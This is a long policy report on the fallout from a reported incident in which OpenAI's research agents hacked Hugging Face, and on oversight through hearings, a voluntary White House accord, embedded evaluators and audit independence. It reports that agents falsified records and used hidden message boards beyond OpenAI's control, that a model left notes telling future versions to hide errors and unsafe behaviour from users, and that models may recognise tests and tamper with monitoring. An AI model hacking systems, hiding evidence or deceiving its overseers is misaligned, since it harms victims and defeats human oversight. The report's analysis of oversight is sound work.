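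More OpenAI staff left over the following weeks. David Robinson resigned and criticised the company's attitude to risk. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The three wrote to the board that they had acted within their duties. A research manager replied that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

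Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. Either way, staff who see colleagues lose their jobs may tell outside reviewers less, and a reviewer with six days on site needs their help to know where to look.

The three researchers' letter was mainly about the reasoning that models write out before they act. The researchers feared that human supervisors would become unable to read it. The manager fully agreed that people must be able to check it, Mediafax reported. METR had used this reasoning to work out why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A similar incident with newer models could therefore be harder to investigate.

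### Hawley's 16 questions

Hawley, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September with a six-page letter to Altman, which Axios first reported. He asked 16 questions and requested answers and related documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing despite signs of rogue activity, and he asked for every case since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

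Hawley called OpenAI "reckless", writing that it knew the agents were misbehaving and let the test go on. The published evidence supported only part of this. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but that does not show that it knew about the danger and carried on. METR and Redwood had not examined what OpenAI's staff knew.

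The same day, Blumenthal (2026) also sent Altman a letter, with answers due by 24 September. The letter raised the more damaging possibility that OpenAI knew before the breach that its agents were communicating outside its control. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company had learned of this by June, at least a month before the breach, and cut off access. Blumenthal's office published the full text in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*.

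Blumenthal argued that the incident showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing" of the kind his 2025 bill with Hawley would require. But that bill relies mainly on testing by the Department of Energy, not on outside auditors.

By then OpenAI had changed its position. In May 2025 Altman had told the Senate that federal standards were not needed. On the day of the two letters, the company, through its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). This brought OpenAI closer to Altman's 2023 testimony, although the reported proposals did not include licences.

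### The coalition letter

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group whose full name is Americans for Responsible Innovation, they asked for three things in any federal AI law:

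- binding safety standards set by government, not by AI companies
- mandatory and independent audits, with more testing of models before release
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to add stricter rules

Together, the first two demands would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that the developer largely writes the standard. The signatories welcomed recent voluntary agreements to share information but pointed out that the companies decide how far these agreements go. The letter did not settle who should choose or pay the auditors.

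### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley held his hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", the day after AI company leaders signed the White House accord. The witnesses came from outside the developers, though some had worked with or for them.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, said that agents can now complete tasks that would take a human expert days, and that they work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He wanted both government and companies to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Other companies could then learn from incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Several senators supported the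 idea.

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, which he left in 2024, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research itself, and put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. His group has since moved its forecasts earlier. He told the senators that automated research could involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that people would then oversee the AIs much as a board of directors oversees a company, relying on the AIs' own explanations of their work.

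He gave three reasons why people may find it harder to notice when such systems pursue the wrong goals. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and their written reasoning is becoming less informative. They are also getting better at hacking, which could let them hide the evidence. The July incident offers some support for the last point, since the agents falsified records. But METR found that the falsification was small-scale, which suggests that the agents were still far from hiding everything.

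Kokotajlo recommended much more openness, including disclosure of incident logs to third parties. He complained that METR had investigated only one of several incidents, and compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. He also recommended cutting the share of computing power that the two companies use for AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10 percent. He argued that this would slow the race and free computing power for safety research and useful products. The cut would be a far greater intervention than an audit, and its value depends heavily on whether his forecast is right.

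Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers would have the access of an employee throughout a model's development. He also asked it to require monitoring and reasoning that people can read, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Embedded evaluation would address the main weakness of the July investigation, in which outsiders arrived after the event and saw one week of it. A legal requirement would create demand for Apollo's work, but few people outside the AI companies know as much about what such testing requires.

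### Who should pay for the damage

Hawley's main interest was liability, as it had been in 2023. "If you make a faulty product and it causes people harm," he said, you have to pay. Altman and Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, and companies were asking for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Hawley rejected the exemption and accused the companies of wanting to write their own regulations.

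Liability has an advantage over inspection, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for risks no regulator has thought of. But ordinary product liability fits the July incident poorly, because it usually covers products a company has sold or supplied, and the prototype had never left OpenAI.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, depends on what a person knew or intended, which makes it hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system without anyone instructing it to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested amending the act so that victims could sue the developer or the company using the agent. He also proposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for deaths and serious injuries tied to such attacks. The strict liability rule would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody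 was reported hurt.

Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" White House accord as unenforceable, because a company could decide it was no longer morally bound. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also thought voluntary measures were too weak to protect critical infrastructure. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### Whether OpenAI answered

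As of early December, there is no public sign that OpenAI has answered Hawley's 16 questions. Its known response is a press statement in which spokesman Nate Evans pointed to the investigation and detailed report the company had already completed. Altman answered one of Senator Kennedy's questions in much the same way in 2023. Hawley sent a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI could miss the deadline without breaking the law.

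On the day of the hearing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI about the breach and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. In mid-November Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had broken California's unfair competition law by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). Whether or not the allegations are proven, the lawsuit gives the state a legal route to the internal records that Casar and Hawley could only request.

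Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

### Cantwell's six principles

On 7 October Cantwell published a plan for regulating frontier AI, built on six principles that the Senate Commerce Committee lists in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026):

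1. Clear and enforceable federal safety standards for developing and releasing frontier AI.
2. Continuous testing, review and auditing to check that companies meet them.
3. Transparency and accountability, through disclosure, oversight and consequences for violations.
4. Partnerships between government and industry that benefit the public.
5. Protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of important AI decisions.
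6. American leadership in getting other countries to adopt common safety and security standards.

The first two would change the most. NIST would write measurable standards for catastrophic risks with other agencies' help, and a company could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that the model met them. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, which cannot delay a release. Cantwell's standards would also cover agents escaping from secure test environments, so the July incident evidently influenced the plan. An audit before release would not by itself have prevented the breach, because the prototype was never up for release. Preventing such incidents depends on the standards for development.

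### From testimony to bills

Of the issues raised at the hearing, liability moved fastest towards legislation. By the next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking. Hawley had wanted lawsuits against AI developers for three years, so the incident probably explains the timing better than the testimony.

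The MONITOR Act also includes a check before release, but it requires approval, whereas Cantwell had asked for an audit. The Hawley and Murphy plan does not include the cut in research computing that Kokotajlo proposed. Three weeks before the hearing, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the closest proposal to that cut, a bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules.

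Evaluators first gained employee-level access through a private agreement. Anthropic gave METR this access two weeks after Hobbhahn testified, on terms that Anthropic helped to set. The hearing may have encouraged this, but such an agreement would normally take longer than two weeks to negotiate.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to public anger and not a path to real regulation. The lack of answers supports that view. But at the 2026 hearing, senators could question the head of an organisation that had studied OpenAI's agents from inside the company and published its findings. In May 2023 the witnesses were Altman, an IBM executive and an academic critic, and senators had to rely on Altman for facts about OpenAI's tests.

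Congress had heard from industry in June 2026, when Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified at a House hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection hosts hearing on AI security*. One drawback of leaving developers off the September panel was that nobody there could explain under oath why OpenAI had limited METR to a single week.

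Lawmakers could ask the company that question at a future hearing. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over subpoena power on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and his Democratic successor will decide whether to continue the investigation.

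## The White House accord and auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026, the day before Josh Hawley's hearing on rogue AI, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls, which no federal law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI soon went further and agreed to let outside researchers work inside them, though on quite different terms.

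### The four layers

The accord is only about 300 words long. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of it, each company will set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
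2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the clause on hacking followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic alone had reported four incidents. The first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so it could cover a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The federal review of new models does not cover such prototypes.

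In the 2023 pledges, companies promised tests by independent experts but no outside check on their controls as a whole, and the pledges included no role for boards. The accord improves on both points. Its main weakness, as with the Illinois audit, is that the company largely sets the standard, because the auditor checks only whether the controls work as intended.

A company may also choose between an auditor and an evaluator, so it could have its models tested without anyone checking whether staff follow its procedures.

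Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch that day, but neither company signed. Both had signed the 2023 pledges and the EU's Code of Practice, so they evidently don't object to such promises in general.

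### Who wrote the accord

After the closed-door lunch, Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Later reporting gives Zuckerberg most of the credit. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president five days earlier. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, while Huang gathered support for it.

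Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but Zuckerberg's remark on the day fits what they said.

The administration had been considering something stricter. Some senior officials wanted a body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. In mid-August Zuckerberg told Trump by phone that he opposed it, according to Politico reporting retold in Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had proposed a looser, voluntary alternative modelled on the Motion Picture Association,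 the film studios' trade group. Musk supported that approach.

About six weeks after the call, the president signed a text that Zuckerberg had drafted, which included no such regulator. This is stronger evidence of industry influence than most of the cases Birhane and colleagues counted, because it connects a private conversation to a particular policy. But it doesn't prove that the call was the reason the regulator was left out. Trump had dismissed worries about AI as a "hoax" and might have rejected the regulator anyway. The industry was also divided, with the head of one leading laboratory on the other side.

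### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

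Trump's announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, gave the Force the task of keeping America in the lead. The Force will also handle the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, a much broader group than the guests at the lunch. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

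Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could in theory give the accord some legal force. It can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it. But the accord does not give the commission this job, and Ferguson would have to act against companies whose success the Force is supposed to promote.

The accord itself contained no deadlines. After the Force met the companies on 3 December, the White House announced several.

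| Date | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and its power to stop work |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal controls | How demanding the controls will be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
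| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet, or finds a failure |

The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes only the board meeting as something the companies "will aim" to do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no date for publishing a report or fixing a fault that an auditor finds. The companies also promised in September to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices, but they did not say when they would agree on them.

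Under the deadlines, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that month to improve the draft standards, but it would then have to judge controls it had helped to design.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei had already promised outside scrutiny on 12 September, in an essay that called on the industry to improve models more slowly. He said Anthropic would embed evaluators, who could see how the company makes decisions and question the staff who make them.

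Agreeing on terms was difficult. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Details of how a company trains its models can be both valuable to competitors and essential evidence about risk. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic became more flexible as they went on.

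On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun work. Their access and right to publish set this arrangement apart from earlier ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories defined in advance.

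Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR because METR may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six-person team's work. These precautions are reasonable, as METR agreed a month later to assess OpenAI too. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

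METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in early November, shows how much a company can withhold without a veto. The report examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, so this assessment may have had separate terms. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

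METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than most company safety reports offer. They still can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

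Anthropic has a separate arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so its interests are closer to the industry's than METR's are. In October, Accenture still had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

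### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has already found a worrying example from training, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that told future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News'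 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The other three have different tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is more a technical consultant than an inspector.

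This is a big improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, when three outsiders had six days at the company, but it is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

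Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Few employees may want to approach them on those terms after the dismissal of three safety researchers weeks earlier.

Even in approved conversations, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule guards against publishing a rumour or one person's misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of a report when no other evidence exists. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

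OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and can ask for a delay in publication. It may not withhold or redact something simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings, much as METR can at Anthropic. The two companies differ more in what the outsiders can discover. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR roughly as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, whereas Apollo has to stay within the claims, models and periods that OpenAI agreed to.

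A narrow scope helps because six people cannot examine everything in four months, and a precise claim is easier to test than a general promise that models are safe. But it is less likely to catch problems nobody thought to include. An assessment limited to particular models and dates could easily have missed the hidden message boards that OpenAI's agents used in the summer.

### The six questions

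| | The accord | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Each company, until they agree on shared practices | METR, using its own methods | Not settled | OpenAI and each assessor agree on what to assess |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Not specified, though "hire" suggests the company | METR raises money for its risk assessments | Anthropic | Unclear |
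| What may the assessor see? | Not specified | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with a few exceptions | Less than METR | Selected models, code, data and records |
| Who reads the findings? | The board committee | The public, with redactions | Not settled | The public, with redactions |
| Who can compel a correction? | The board committee | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI |

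METR is the most independent of these assessors. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so it could keep operating if Anthropic stopped cooperating, and it can publish a damaging conclusion without permission. Apollo is also free to reach its own conclusions, but it depends more on OpenAI for the evidence.

Both arrangements exist only because the companies agreed to them, and US law would let either company decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be cautious in its criticism, even if it takes no fee.

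The accord offers even less assurance. The EU's code and the Illinois audit law both specify what makes an assessor independent, while the accord uses the word without defining it. Under the accord, a board committee can require the company to fix a fault, which no outside assessor can do. But the committee's members are company directors, who have a duty to shareholders as well as a new duty to oversee safety.

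### The case for the accord

The best argument for the accord is its speed. It was signed five days after the state dinner, while Congress had held hearings on AI for more than three years without passing a law on frontier models. If the companies meet the December deadline, all six will have an outside auditor a year before the Illinois audit requirement starts. A federal law that blocked state rules would not affect the companies' promise.

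Supporters also see value in leaving companies some freedom. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with the room needed for innovation, including in safety. Methods for testing frontier models change quickly, so a detailed rule written in September could have locked in poor ones.

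AP noted that companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. The accord may therefore change little for Anthropic and OpenAI. It could matter more for the other signatories, which will find it harder to call outside audits impractical when their competitors have them.

The accord could also lead to a law. Its text states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start, though Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. Legislators would learn from a year of audits what auditors need to see and what the work costs. But they would be starting from a text that companies drafted, and some of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected voluntary promises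 to shape regulation in this way.

### The case against it

The accord sets no common standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a single auditor for the industry or specify a testing method. Six auditors could apply six different sets of rules, so a clean report on one company would be little help in comparing it with another. The companies meet regularly and might eventually agree on a standard, but it could be only as strict as the least careful company will accept.

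The companies face no penalty for breaking the promises. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump expects the companies to be "policing each other", but the accord gives none of them a right to inspect a competitor.

He also argued that they would behave because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. He is probably right about a disaster that makes the news. But a weak safeguard that has not yet failed puts little at stake, because customers and investors don't know about it. An auditor might well find it, but under the accord, the report goes to the company's own board, and no one is required to publish it.

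## What keeps a paid auditor independent

Under the Illinois law, and probably under the White House accord, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Even without a bribe, the auditor can favor the client by giving it the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear.

Economists have measured how much this incentive can distort audits, using a field experiment with factories in western India.

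### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to conduct audits.

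Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

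In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, at the same points in the plant and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
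4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks to put all the pollutants on one scale, then averaged the scores. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

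Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported particle levels in boiler smoke just below the legal limit at 73 percent of these plants and above it at 7 percent. The colleges found levels just below the limit at 19 percent and above it at 59 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

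The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly where the new ones applied, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a cut of 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

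Honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because the other plants had less reason to fear the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

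The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants got all four together. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence that the bonuses helped. Two years was also too short to tell whether auditors and checkers would eventually collude. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to approve random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, and it introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot use assignments to do favours.

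### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can shop for a lenient auditor, as a textile mill can. A regulator could stop this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

Certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are common proposals for AI audits. Gujarat's old system had all three, but they did not prevent widespread false reporting, because the plants still chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the work.

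Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. A pollutant has an agreed unit, a standard measurement method and a legal limit, so two honest teams at the same outlet should get similar numbers. There is no agreed measure of the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so two competent evaluators could test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. A bonus for matching the checker would then reward agreement, which may not be the same as accuracy.

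However, some parts of an AI audit do have right answers. A second team can check whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether rerunning a test gives the same score, and whether managers followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues suggest having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would be the closest equivalent to a back-check.

Random assignment would also need adjusting for frontier developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and a team could inspect a plant in a day. A frontier developer may take months to understand, so changing its auditor every year would waste much of what the auditor had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing.

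### Accountants and aircraft inspectors

American accountants largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen both audit and consulting fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also limited the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

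Congress did not change who hires the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the act did not require it. Brundage and colleagues find that financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest and still focuses on procedure at the expense of larger problems. The public also tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors do not promise that.

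Credit ratings offer more direct evidence about the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake. Rating agencies are large, expert firms with reputations to protect, so the problem is not confined to small firms selling cheap reports.

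The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The agency could have refused to certify the plane, a power that no AI auditor has. But it relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about the software, and its power to refuse was of little use if it didn't know what was wrong.

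### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It is a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). That month Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit to show readers how much confidence an audit report deserved. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates.

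| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through a test account, and a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, a version without safeguards, incident records, staff | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
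| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident computing records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they thought the third might become possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if audits became compulsory, but they also know better than most people what developers withhold.

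At the first level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Strict independence rules would add little there, because even an impartial auditor cannot report information it has not seen. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors can.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company instead of a single model. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than its public products.

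### Who pays, and who changes sides

AVERI's proposals would forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, as the Illinois law does. Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. They list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, businesses that use AI, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. They do not choose among these because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. At the third level, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

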